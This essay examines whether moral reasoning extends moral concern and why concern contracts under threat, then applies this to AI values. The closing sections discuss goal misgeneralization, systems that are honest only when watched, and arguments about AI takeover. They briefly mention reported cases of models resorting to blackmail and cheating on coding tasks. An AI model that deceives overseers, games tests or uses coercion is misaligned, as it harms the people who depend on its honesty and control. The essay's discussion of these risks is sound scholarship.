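The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar think moral reasoning usually starts from particular cases rather than abstract principles. In what they call *consistency reasoning*, people notice that they are treating two cases differently, can't find a difference that matters, and revise one of their responses. Someone who is outraged when a neighbor beats a dog, but doesn't mind how farmers treat pigs, might start to worry about pigs. She could also become consistent by caring less about the dog. Campbell and Kumar argue that accurate information, such as what pigs can feel, makes people more likely to extend their concern.

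Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, find the evidence for this account very weak. Campbell and Kumar rely on experiments in which the order of trolley cases affects people's judgments. In one, people who had first considered pushing a man to his death judged flipping the switch about half a point worse on a seven-point scale. They may have been trying to be consistent, but there are several other explanations. The change was small and did not involve extending moral concern to outsiders.

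The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that reasoning mostly defends verdicts people have already reached. He asked people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who secretly make love once, use two kinds of contraception and feel closer afterwards. Most people said this was wrong and mentioned birth defects or emotional harm. When the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded both, many kept their judgment but said they couldn't explain it, which Haidt calls *moral dumbfounding*.

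Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) found that many participants did not believe the story's assurances that no harm would follow, so they did have a reason for their judgment. Incest is also an unusually hard test for reasoning because people tend to have a strong aversion to it.

Better evidence for Haidt's view comes from people who reason about morality for a living. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethics professors behaved no better than other professors on measures including giving to charity, answering students' emails and returning library books. The order in which cases are presented also affects professional philosophers' judgments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*.

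Haidt does allow that other people's arguments can change someone's intuitions. This is close to what the economist Gunnar Myrdal reported in his 1944 study of American racism, one of Singer's main examples. Myrdal thought that a white American could easily rationalize his prejudices when left alone, but that in public discussion someone else would usually answer him with a principle about all human beings that he also claimed to hold.

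### Frederick Douglass's argument

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, used an argument of this kind in an 1852 speech in Rochester, New York. He said that Virginia punished 72 crimes with death if a Black person committed them, but only two of the same crimes if a white person did. He also pointed to the laws against teaching the enslaved to read. Nobody makes such laws about farm animals, so slaveholders already treated the enslaved as intelligent and responsible human beings. His listeners also believed that human beings have a right to liberty, so they could not consistently defend slavery.

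Someone who defended slavery but believed in liberty could resolve the contradiction by giving up the belief in liberty. The Virginian writer George Fitzhugh did this in the 1850s, arguing that slavery was the best condition for many white workers too. Extending his defense of slavery to them made his position more consistent but also much worse morally.

Douglass doubted that his audience needed more arguments. "It is not light that is needed, but fire," he told them. Historians have no record of how many people changed their minds because of such reasoning rather than sympathy, religious feeling or loyalty to friends. Some successful arguments may not have been impartial. The philosopher Agnes Tam, whom Rehren and Blunden quote, thinks British abolitionists succeeded by appealing to British honor.

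### Can a class change what students eat?

Experiments can show whether arguments change behavior now. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at a Californian university. About half read an article against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional video. The others had a similar lesson on charity. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 students. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable change in purchases, while his coauthors had expected a substantial one.

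*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) repeated the experiment with 730 students, only half of whom were shown a film of factory farms. This time the comparison group was students who were not taking the courses. The table shows the share of purchases that contained meat before and after the lesson.

| Group | All purchases | Purchases of $4.99 or more |
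|---|---|---|
| 2020, lesson on meat | 28% → 25% | 52% → 45% |
| 2020, lesson on charity | 28% → 29% | 52% → 52% |
| 2023, lesson with film | 30% → 21% | 51% → 37% |
| 2023, lesson without film | 30% → 25% | 50% → 47% |
| 2023, no lesson | 31% → 30% | 52% → 53% |

This is good evidence that a lesson can change what students buy, but weaker evidence that the argument caused the change. Without the film, the decline was barely significant for purchases overall and not significant for the larger ones, though receipts were available for only 57 students in that group. In the first trial, students' opinions about factory farming barely predicted what they bought (a correlation of −0.13). All the instructors who taught the lesson on meat in 2020 were vegetarians, but the 2023 results were similar for students whose instructors ate meat.

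Social influence may also have mattered. At the end of each 2023 class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5 to 79 percent, although every class had read the same article. In one class, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

It is unclear how long such changes last. Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave economics students a talk about meat, the climate and health. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the share of the students' meals that contained meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent, then returned almost to its earlier level within the academic year. In a later analysis, however, Jalil's team found a reduction that lasted three years. Most attempts to persuade people to eat less meat are less effective. Seth Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur (2025) combined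 41 randomized studies of such attempts and found an average effect of only about 0.07 standard deviations, though many of the attempts did not use moral arguments.

### Impartial choices and appeals for money

Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) tried to encourage impartial thinking more directly, by asking people to imagine that they were equally likely to be anyone affected by a choice. Philosophers call this the *veil of ignorance*. The researchers ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants in total. In one, people chose whether a real donation would go to an American charity or a more effective one in India. Just over half of those who had done the exercise chose the Indian charity, compared with a little over a third of the others. The exercise evidently helped some people to disregard nationality, at least briefly, but it also came close to identifying the impartial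 answer for them.

Studies of whether philosophical arguments increase charitable giving have had mixed results. Matthew Lindauer and colleagues (2020) found that a philosophical argument raised donations about as much as a picture of a child in need did. In four experiments by Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2024), a story about a child raised donations by about $1 out of a possible $10, but philosophical arguments had little or no effect.

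Some arguments may be more persuasive than others. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest to find one that would increase donations, and Lindauer and Singer wrote the winning entry. They pointed out that $25 can prevent a child in a poor country from going blind, and that most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight. Refusing to give therefore implies that the other child matters less than a thousandth as much as one's own. People who read this gave about $4 of a possible $10, compared with about $2.60 in the control group. The argument clearly appeals to consistency, but it also makes readers picture a blind child, so the reasoning may not explain the whole increase.

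### Other causes of wider concern

Singer accepts that reasoning was not the only cause of wider moral concern. He cites the sociologist Edward Westermarck, who thought that sympathy spread as villages became parts of nations and people had more to do with one another. People who have more contact with another group tend to be less prejudiced against it, though tolerant people may also seek more contact. Salma Mousa (2020) avoided this problem by randomly assigning Iraqi Christian soccer players to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslims. Those with Muslim teammates treated Muslim players better, but there was little sign that they also treated Muslim strangers better. Rehren and Blunden cite research suggesting that contact works mainly by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by giving people new information to reason about.

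Trade gives people a reason to treat strangers fairly. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010) found that in societies where people bought more of their food, they shared money more equally with anonymous partners. But trade can also involve harming others, as the Atlantic slave trade did. In an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013), people were more willing to let a mouse die for money when they were bargaining with someone than when they decided alone.

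Jonathan Schulz, Henrich and colleagues (2019) argue that the medieval Western Church's ban on cousin marriage broke up large kin networks and forced people to rely on strangers. Populations that spent longer under the ban now tend to trust strangers more. This fits the survey of 60 countries in which people from places with a history of tight kinship were slightly less universalist. However, western Europeans had lived under such rules for centuries when they built the Atlantic slave trade. Weaker kin ties may have made later changes easier, but they can't explain why abolition came when it did.

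The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argues that people who grow up safe and well fed become more tolerant, and the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell hold a related view. Security may help explain the growing acceptance of gay people in rich countries. It is a weaker explanation for changes in favoritism toward compatriots and friends, since people in richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist in the same survey.

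Organized protest explains the timing of many legal changes better than any of these. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that powerful people are poor judges of arguments against their privileges, and that they often reconsider only when the people they exclude resist. But protest can also involve reasoning, because protesters need to persuade allies. Douglass, for example, both organized and made arguments.

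### How to tell a cause from an accompaniment

Moral arguments that spread during the same decades as moral change may have caused it, or people may have used them to defend views they had adopted for other reasons. Rehren and Blunden say that to tell which happened, researchers would need to show that the same individuals encountered the argument and then changed their views. They would also need to rule out other causes of both the exposure and the change, such as education or growing wealth, and find evidence that people reasoned in between.

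Data on whole populations cannot establish that reasoning extends moral concern. Suppose that over ten years, 400 people in a town of 1,000 read an argument against factory farming, and 400 people come to oppose the practice. The new opponents could be the people who read the argument, or they could be 400 others who copied their friends while the argument persuaded none of its readers. The totals for the town would be the same in either case.

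Rehren and Blunden conclude that we have no idea whether reasoning causes moral progress. Their conclusion is reasonable for the claim they examine, which is that many people reason their way to better views. They set aside the possibility that a few people do so and everyone else follows because of law, prestige or conformity. This seems more plausible, because one determined campaigner can have far more influence than a student who eats slightly less meat. It is just as hard to test on historical cases, however.

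A better experiment would give one group an argument about pigs and another group an equally vivid description of pigs with no argument, then ask both about sheep several months later. Concern should extend to sheep much more among people who accepted the argument than among people whom the description only made feel sorry for pigs. Researchers could also give a third group an argument with an obvious flaw. If the flawed argument worked as well as the sound one, the quality of the reasoning probably wasn't what changed people's minds.

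## When does moral concern contract?

In Nazi Germany, an official manual told schoolteachers to teach the golden rule, but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". Singer took the spread of that rule as evidence that reasoning leads people toward impartiality, but a government could teach the rule while limiting whom it covered. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, cite this instruction as an example of *moral regression*, the loss of concern that a society had already extended to some group. They try to use a single mechanism to explain why concern widens in some periods and shrinks in others.

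### Armor that grows where there is danger

Some species of water flea grow spines and helmets, but only if the water they develop in contains chemical traces of predators. Armor takes energy to grow and slows the flea down, so it is worth having only where predators are likely. Biologists call a trait *adaptively plastic* if it evolved to develop differently depending on such cues.

Buchanan and Powell propose that exclusive morality, which gives outsiders little or no weight, is a trait of this kind. In their view, people develop it when they grow up among cues that once signaled danger from other groups, such as attack, competition for scarce resources, infectious disease and newcomers who take without contributing. But hostility also rules out trade, marriage and alliances with those groups. Since outsiders were sometimes dangerous and sometimes useful, people who could adjust would have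 done better than people who were always hostile. Buchanan and Powell first compare the mechanism to a toggle but accept that a dial is a better image, since moralities can be more or less inclusive.

An invented example shows what the theory predicts. Suppose that a peaceful meeting with strangers gains a group 2 units of food and a violent one costs it 8. If q is the chance of violence, approaching strangers pays on average when

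(1 − q) × 2 > q × 8, or q < 20 percent

If trade raises the gain from a peaceful meeting to 8, the limit rises to 50 percent. But people can act only on their own estimate of q. A group that faces a 10 percent risk and believes it is 30 percent will stay hostile and miss the gains from trade. The theory therefore makes at least four predictions:

- Danger, scarcity and disease should make people more hostile to outsiders.
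- Opportunities to gain from outsiders should offset some of that hostility.
- A false belief in a threat should work as well as a real threat.
- If the comparison with fleas is close, experiences in childhood should matter most.

Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good" because they expect it to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions of the ancestral setting. Escaping those conditions makes wider concern possible but doesn't guarantee it. Buchanan and Powell also think favoritism toward one's own group varies less with circumstances than hostility does, so they expect even very safe people to keep favoring their friends and compatriots.

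### How propaganda supplies the cues

Nazi propagandists portrayed Jews as plague-carrying rats and as a bacillus, and propagandists in Rwanda called Tutsis cockroaches. Buchanan and Powell think such images arouse the fear and disgust that people feel toward sources of infection, and weaken the inhibition against hurting a fellow human. They add that propagandists need to deny their victims' humanity only because most listeners already believe that human beings deserve some consideration.

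People treated as outsiders can live in the same society. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century described people with supposedly bad genes as parasites and carriers of hereditary disease. They calculated what several generations of "defectives" would cost everyone else, and warned that civilization was in danger. Their movement flourished in some of the richest and safest countries of the time, so the theory can explain it only if its supporters falsely believed they were under threat.

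A group's false belief that another group is hostile can also make the other group hostile. If the first group arms itself, the second may take this as aggression and respond in kind.

David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared Rwandan villages that could receive an anti-Tutsi radio station with villages where hills blocked the signal. He estimated that the broadcasts caused about 10 percent of participation in the genocide. But the broadcasts also told listeners that the authorities supported the killing, and a Tutsi-led rebel army really was fighting the government, so the study does not isolate the effect of a false belief. In Germany, Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) found that Nazi radio was most persuasive in areas with a history of antisemitism and backfired in areas where there had been little.

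Sauer (2019) points out in *Butchering Benevolence* that, by the same reasoning, real hardship may not make people exclusive if they fail to notice it. The theory is therefore mainly about perceived threat, and researchers who measure only poverty or death rates are testing it indirectly.

### Scarcity and disease

In four laboratory experiments, Amy Krosch and David Amodio (2014) studied how scarcity affects perceptions of race. Participants led to think about scarcity needed to see fewer typically Black features before they classified a mixed-race face as Black. They also pictured Black faces as darker and more stereotypical. When other people saw images based on what the participants had pictured, they gave less money to the faces from the scarcity condition. Scarcity may therefore affect whom people see as an outsider, as well as how they treat outsiders. But the manipulations were brief,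 so we cannot infer from them what years of poverty do.

Historical evidence on whether scarcity narrows moral concern is mixed. Carl Hovland and Robert Sears reported in 1940 that lynchings in the American South rose when cotton prices fell, but Donald Green and colleagues (1998) found that the relationship was fragile and that unemployment did not predict hate crimes in New York City. Buchanan and Powell cite evidence that racism and xenophobia increase in severe downturns, and they note that abolition and concern for animals spread after productivity began growing rapidly in eighteenth-century Europe. That is only a rough correlation, and the Atlantic slave trade was also at its height late in that century. In the survey of 60 countries, people in richer countries were not more universalist.

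The evidence on disease is even more disputed. Buchanan and Powell rely on work by the biologists Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill, who found that people in places with more infectious disease tend to have stronger family ties and be more religious. Fincher and Thornhill explain this as a defense against strangers' germs. But these places also tend to be poor and badly governed, and neighboring countries are not independent cases because they share much of their history.

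In a survey of 11,501 people in 30 countries, Joshua Tybur and colleagues (2016) found that disease levels and sensitivity to disgust predicted attachment to traditional norms better than they predicted support for barriers between groups. Florian van Leeuwen and Michael Bang Petersen (2018) found that people in the United States and India avoided contact with someone who looked infected, but were not especially likely to avoid someone from another group. Yet Petersen and other colleagues had found that Americans and Danes who are easily disgusted are more opposed to immigration. Fear of infection may affect some political attitudes even if people don't see every foreigner as a carrier.

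In a more direct test during the Czech COVID-19 lockdown, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues let 2,186 people reduce other people's payments. Drawing participants' attention to the pandemic made them more hostile to foreigners, including Americans and citizens of other European Union countries. This fits the theory well, although it shows the effect of thinking about a threat rather than growing up with one.

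However, Gallup's worldwide surveys found that more people reported helping a stranger during the pandemic than before it. Most of those strangers were presumably neighbors or compatriots, and people can become kinder to them while becoming harsher toward foreigners.

### What war does to generosity

If danger narrows concern, people who have suffered in a war should favor their own group more. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalyzed data from 16 studies that compared people with different exposure to wartime violence. In experimental games, exposure raised generosity and cooperation toward members of their own group by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect on behavior toward outsiders was 0.04 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero.

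One of these studies took place in Sierra Leone eight years after people were exposed to its civil war. Direct victims of the violence were 23 percentage points less likely than others to choose selfishly when their partner came from their own village, but showed no comparable difference when the partner came from a distant one. In another study there, young soccer players who had seen more violence gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents, and received more penalty cards during matches.

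War seems to widen the gap between insiders and outsiders, as the theory predicts, but mostly because people treat insiders better, which is not quite a contraction of concern. Bauer and colleagues had only four estimates of behavior toward outsiders, compared with 12 for insiders, so they could have missed a modest decline in how people treat outsiders. Their studies also compare people within a society, so they cannot show how a war changes the society as a whole. Victims may have differed from other people before the violence, although researchers in most of the studies tried to adjust for this.

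Even the evolutionary explanation is uncertain. Victims of ordinary crime become more active in their communities by about as much as victims of war do, even though many criminals belong to the victim's own group. Other explanations are possible, since people who have lost their savings may need their neighbors more, and some survivors of trauma come to value relationships more highly.

Violence within a community can make its members less trusting or less generous toward one another. In Tajikistan, rival sides often lived in the same villages, and people exposed to the civil war later trusted their fellow villagers less. Anselm Hager and colleagues (2019) studied Osh, a city in Kyrgyzstan where rioters killed hundreds of ethnic Uzbeks in 2010. Uzbeks in the neighborhoods that suffered most became less generous to the Kyrgyz majority and, by the same amount, to one another. Interviews suggested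 that they felt other Uzbeks had abandoned them.

Liberia is the clearest case of hardship increasing help to outsiders. When refugees from Ivory Coast arrived in 2010 and 2011, Alexandra Hartman and Benjamin Morse studied which of about 1,500 Liberians took them in. Those who had experienced violence in Liberia's civil war hosted more refugees, and a larger share of their guests came from other ethnic and religious groups. (Bauer and colleagues left out an earlier version of this study because hosting refugees was not comparable to their other measures.) Suffering may have helped these Liberians imagine what the refugees were going through. The theory is compatible with sympathy in dangerous places, but it does not predict more sympathy among the people hurt most.

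### Terrorism and the war in Ukraine

Terrorist attacks happen without warning, so researchers can compare people interviewed just before and just after one. Joscha Legewie (2013) did this with the 2002 bombing in Bali, which occurred during a European survey. Attitudes toward immigrants worsened in only some of the nine countries studied, and local economic conditions and personal contact with immigrants helped explain the difference. Amélie Godefroidt (2023) combined more than 300 studies and found that terrorism increases hostility toward outsiders, but only modestly on average.

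The Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought war close to many Europeans. In 2016 and again in 2022, Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner asked people in 15 European countries the same questions about asylum seekers, with about 33,000 participants in all. Support for accepting asylum seekers had risen slightly by 2022, and sympathy for Ukrainians did not come at the expense of other groups. This counts against the idea that a nearby danger makes people hostile to outsiders in general. Buchanan and Powell could plausibly answer that Europeans saw Russia as the threat and Ukrainians as allies against it, but they would then need to specify which outsiders people will blame.

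### Can a switch set in childhood change adults?

A water flea takes its form during a short period of development and keeps it for life. Clarke therefore thinks the flea is a poor model for human morality, and that Buchanan and Powell would do better to compare morality to a response that can turn on and off throughout life. They do write that groups could switch "within and across generations", but most of their argument concerns the conditions in which people grow up.

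Some evidence supports a special role for childhood. In Sierra Leone, violence affected generosity most among people who had experienced it as children or adolescents. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) found that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still much more antisemitic decades later than Germans born earlier or later. But schools and youth organizations had taught them antisemitism, so a strong effect of early teaching would explain this as well as an evolved switch would.

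Other changes happen much too fast for a developmental switch to explain. The FBI recorded 28 hate crimes against Muslims in the United States in 2000, 481 in 2001 and 155 in 2002. In one study that Bauer and colleagues analyzed, Israeli senior citizens became more willing to punish unfairness and reward cooperation during the 2006 war with Hezbollah, but only temporarily.

Both kinds of change could occur if childhood sets how strongly a person reacts to threats and later events set off the reaction. Researchers could test this by comparing siblings who moved from a dangerous country to a safe one at different ages. If childhood matters in this way, the sibling who left at 14 should, 20 years later, react more strongly to news of an attack than the one who left at 3. If only present circumstances matter, they should react equally strongly.

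### Does the theory depend on a warlike past?

Buchanan and Powell mostly accept that morality evolved amid frequent fighting between groups, a premise that many researchers dispute. Clarke suggests that morality may have begun with shared child-rearing instead. Hunter-gatherer women have a baby every two or three years, about twice as often as chimpanzees, and each child depends on others for food for around 15 years. A mother with several dependent children needed help from relatives and campmates, and all of them had to understand the children's needs and control their own tempers. Clarke concedes that this account might make little practical difference, because people raised in safety would probably still be kinder.

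Buchanan argues in *Our Moral Fate*, which he summarizes in a *Précis* (2020), that pressure toward tribalism varied across ancestral environments. The theory therefore depends less on constant war, which would have made a flexible response useless because there would have been no variation to adjust to. Buchanan and Powell also say that their case against fixed tribalism would hold even if the flexibility were not an adaptation.

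These concessions protect the theory from counterexamples but make it harder to test. Its defenders can attribute hostility without a real threat to false beliefs, and tolerance despite a threat to culture or the benefits of trade. Buchanan and Powell reply that philosophers of science no longer treat falsifiability as the decisive test, and that a theory can be worth keeping because it connects many separate findings. That is reasonable for a broad framework, but a government that wants to prevent ethnic violence needs to know which cues matter most, and the framework does not specify them.

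### From tolerance to concern

Persson and Savulescu accept the theory within its limits, but they object that it cannot explain fully inclusive morality. Someone who stops fearing foreigners may trade with them and leave them in peace without caring about them for their own sake, or about chickens and severely disabled people who have nothing to trade. Persson and Savulescu think the theory even rules out such concern, because Buchanan and Powell regard human altruism as fundamentally parochial.

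Buchanan and Powell agree that a lack of threat only makes wider concern possible. They attribute the widening itself to what they call *open-ended normativity*, the ability to examine the rules one has been following and change them. Gibbard, reviewing their book in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, finds the theory highly plausible but asks why people who examine their rules should make them more inclusive rather than less. Buchanan's later book adds that humans became so successful at surviving that they could adopt moralities that did nothing for their reproduction, but this doesn't explain why anyone wanted wider concern.

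Sauer raises the more practical problem that tolerance, if it requires peace and prosperity, is out of reach in the poor and violent places that need it most. He recommends relying on institutions that work regardless of how people feel. In a market, a baker feeds strangers without caring about them, and in an election, a politician has to please a majority to win. His argument is persuasive for trade, but elections can reward politicians for pleasing the majority at a minority's expense. Sauer's remedy also overlaps with the one he criticizes, since Buchanan and Powell list a lack of markets and security among the conditions that make people limit moral concern to their own group. In *Reply to Comments* (2019), they accept some of their critics' points but deny that any of them undermines their main thesis.

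Other critics ask whether narrower concern is always worse. In *Evolutionary Foundations for a Theory of Moral Progress?*, Sterelny agrees that moral thinking is flexible, but argues that Buchanan and Powell simply assume that moralities based on particular relationships are mistaken. Brownstein and Kelly (2019) point out in a review that close ties to family, friends and community are a large part of a good life, and that the global economy that helped spread inclusive values may also have weakened those ties. A woman who stops giving to foreign charities to look after her sick father has narrowed her concern by most measures, but few people would call that moral regression.

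## What does the human case suggest about the values of AI systems?

Someone who grew up treating foreigners fairly may treat them worse once she feels threatened, so her conduct in safe times is an imperfect guide to how she will act under threat. Engineers have a similar worry about AI systems, which acquire their dispositions in training and then have to handle people and tasks that the training did not include. This difference between the cases a system learned from and those it handles later is called a *distribution shift*.

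Suppose a charity trains a program to spot fraudulent requests for help, using 1,000 old letters, 100 of them fraudulent. Spelling mistakes appear in 90 of the fraudulent letters and 45 of the genuine ones. The program learns to flag every letter with a spelling mistake, which sorts 945 of the 1,000 correctly. Then swindlers start using AI to write their letters, and only 5 in 100 fraudulent letters contain a mistake. The program still sorts 860 in every 1,000 letters correctly, but it catches only 5 in 100 frauds instead of 90. Like the insects that lay their eggs on solar panels, it follows a cue that no longer indicates what it used to.

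Another program might have learned to check whether the clinic named in each letter exists. It could have made just as many mistakes in training, and it would have kept working. The charity can't tell from the training results alone which rule its program has learned. Similarly, a system that cares about honesty could give the same answers throughout training as one that is honest only when somebody might check. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where a system competently pursues the right goal in training and a wrong one afterwards.

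### Evolution as the trainer, or upbringing as the training

Writers on AI draw two different analogies between humans and AI systems. One treats natural selection as the trainer and reproductive fitness as its target. The other treats a person's upbringing as the training and her behavior in situations nobody prepared her for as the test.

| | Evolution analogy | Upbringing analogy | AI system |
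|---|---|---|---|
| What the training changes | Genes, over many generations | Connections in one person's brain | Numerical settings in a network |
| Training signal | Surviving offspring | Pleasure, pain, praise, blame and example | Scores for answers, and text to imitate |
| Learned values | Tastes and feelings, such as a liking for sweetness | What the person comes to care about, such as honesty | Whatever dispositions the training produces |
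| New setting | Soda, contraception and cities | Unfamiliar moral situations | New users, tools and powers |
| Test | Does the person still leave descendants? | Does the person behave well? | Does the system do what its designers intended? |

People who use contraception do badly by the evolutionary standard of leaving descendants. This does them no harm, but in the analogy an AI developer is in the position of natural selection, so the developer would bear the loss if an AI system departed from its training goal in a similar way. Upbringing has mixed results. Some Americans who learned to value liberty concluded that nobody should own slaves, while others with much the same upbringing owned slaves.

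### The argument from evolution

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the evolution analogy to argue against building AI systems much more capable than people. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Knowing what process shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in new circumstances. Someone who knew only that selection favored reproduction would not have predicted ice cream, sucralose or contraception.
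2. Developers adjust an AI system until it scores well, so it too will probably end up wanting odd things that happened to go with high scores.
3. A weak system may behave well because it has no better way to get what it wants. A far more capable one could invent its own equivalent of sucralose, which would satisfy its wants without giving the developers what they hoped for.
4. A world full of flourishing people is not the best way to achieve most of the things it might want, so it would kill everyone as a side effect.

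They add that developers will get only one try, because they can test their methods only on systems too weak to defeat them.

Soares's *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* had earlier illustrated the second step with human tastes in food. Humans evolved complicated tastes, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted, rather than a desire for whatever food they think will help them reproduce. Soares expects AI systems to care about similarly specific things that merely correlated with reward in training.

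In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a pessimist responds to the concern that it is risky to predict so much from one species. He says human evolution is our only example of an outer selection process producing a general intelligence. He accepts that natural selection differs from AI training but thinks the differences don't affect his conclusion.

Human evolution supports the second step much better than the fourth. We are not motivated by reproductive fitness as such, but much of what selection favored has lasted through enormous changes. People still avoid injury, although they now watch for cars instead of leopards, and most still love their children. An AI system whose values had drifted as far as ours have might do many things its developers never intended without wanting to kill them. The pessimist in the dialogue thinks a powerful enough system would sacrifice anything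 it did not explicitly value. That is plausible for a system that pushes a single goal to the limit, but human beings, his only example, rarely behave like that.

### Childhood and dog breeding

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks AI training is much more like a person's own learning than like evolution. Natural selection could change only genes, which specify how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each brain then acquired its values from experience. AI training directly adjusts the network that produces the behavior, as learning does in a brain.

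Pope also argues that selection could never have made people value reproductive fitness itself, because nobody in the ancestral setting had the concept. People could not vary in how much they cared about an idea none of them had, so selection had nothing to favor. A *language model*, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text, learns concepts such as honesty and human welfare from that text, and developers can reward conduct that fits them. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope adds that selection could not discourage a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can penalize a system for behavior they don't want.

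He is fairly hopeful because what people care about stays recognizable, even though it differs from the training signal. Someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not wipe them out if she became very powerful. Most people would also refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a family member, even though pleasure helped form their values.

Upbringing is only a partly reassuring model, though. Parents work with a brain that natural selection has already prepared to enjoy company and be upset by a crying child, and an AI system has no such inheritance. Pope himself later began giving more weight to experiments on AI systems.

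Some critics prefer to compare AI training to selective breeding, an evolutionary process in which people select for a purpose. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies and what those dogs must be good at, much as developers choose the text and tasks that a system learns from. The resulting dogs seldom attack people unprompted, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people developed for aggression. The breeders' success is a reason for some optimism about AI if natural selection's failure to make humans value fitness is a reason for pessimism.

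But dog breeders never had to worry about what a dog would do if it were smarter than they were. A superintelligent dog might fill the world with happy dogs and replace us with a new, more devoted kind of owner. AI training also has odd effects that don't seem to occur in dogs or children. For example, training a language model to write insecure code can make it express hostility on unrelated subjects.

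### Would the same argument condemn our grandchildren?

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) that the argument would apply equally to our own descendants, who will also change through selection and training and whose wants we can't predict either. By the same reasoning, they would lose all joy and kill any creature weaker than themselves, so we ought to prevent them from existing. Hanson also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, that we can learn nothing from training about what a mind will later want, and that people can influence AI systems only at the beginning.

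Some of the people Hanson talked to answered that AI systems could change much faster than human descendants, or that human desires are harder to reshape. Hanson replied that culture also changes people quickly and makes them quite pliable. A commenter on the essay gave a better answer. Most ways of banging iron together do not produce an engine, but engineers can improve one because they understand how it works and change it deliberately. Similarly, people who value joy can try to raise children who value it.

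This answer keeps the argument from implying that our grandchildren will have bad values, but it also allows that deliberate, well-informed training can preserve values. The question is then whether AI developers understand their systems as well as engineers understand engines, which is a factual matter we can't settle by studying human evolution.

### Can anyone test the argument?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no evidence. (The three run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have an interest in the answer.) The central chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on a conversation between two fictional aliens and stories about an invented AI company. Meanwhile, millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never appeared in the training data, and they rarely, if ever, catch one plotting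 to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard AI systems' friendly behavior as weak evidence about their values, because companies trained the systems repeatedly until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could explain away anyone's good behavior this way. For example, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

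The book's online appendix lists some evidence of "alien drives", including a model that resorted to blackmail, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues point out that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all distinctly human. That is a fair objection to calling the drives alien, but a very powerful system with ordinary human vices would also be dangerous.

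Some readers replied that a system might start to behave badly only when it was capable enough to succeed, so good behavior now would prove little. This is possible, but it would make the theory hardest to test when tests would be most useful. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances, much as Microsoft can today, but could not defeat humanity. During that period, developers could find and correct problems as they arose.

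To test the idea that trained values lead to unintended behavior in a new setting, researchers must specify what the system learned, which cue it relied on and how the new setting differs from training. Claims about mismatch in human psychology require the same details.

### Extending values when there is no correct answer

To say a system has generalized badly, we need to know what generalizing well would be. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here only for himself, thinks there may often be no single correct answer. Suppose people who have agreed on many ordinary moral questions must decide whether to use pigs in medical experiments. Their existing practices could support more than one verdict, depending on how they refine their concepts. They may still care a great deal which verdict they reach, because one way of extending their values seems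 to be their own, even if they can't describe it.

An AI system would therefore need to learn human habits of reflection as well as human judgments, and different people may reflect differently. Carlsmith expects very advanced systems to be able to reason as people would want, but he is more concerned about whether they will be disposed to do so.

He also thinks some writers exaggerate the problem. Nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that killing everyone or lying about one's motives is undesirable, and a system that is unsure about a harder case can often just ask. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest enough in practice. He worries more about manipulation, because a very capable system could influence people in ways they don't understand. It would then have to apply the concept of manipulation in cases where people could not check the result.

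### Which evolved values should a system learn?

Copying human values faithfully would also copy their faults. Dale and Saad examine *evolutionary debunking arguments*, which hold that natural selection shaped some of our values for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. They compare learning this to discovering that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be correct by coincidence, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Philosophers have made such arguments against retribution, selfishness and the preference for our own species.

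If a debunking argument succeeds, developers may need to remove the value it targets or give it less weight. If people's neglect of animals turned out to be a product of tribal loyalty, for example, a developer would have a reason not to teach it to an AI system. But choosing which values to keep takes moral judgment, and someone who thinks evolution has undermined all our values has none they can rely on to make that judgment. Dale and Saad regard debunking arguments against all our values as the least plausible kind.

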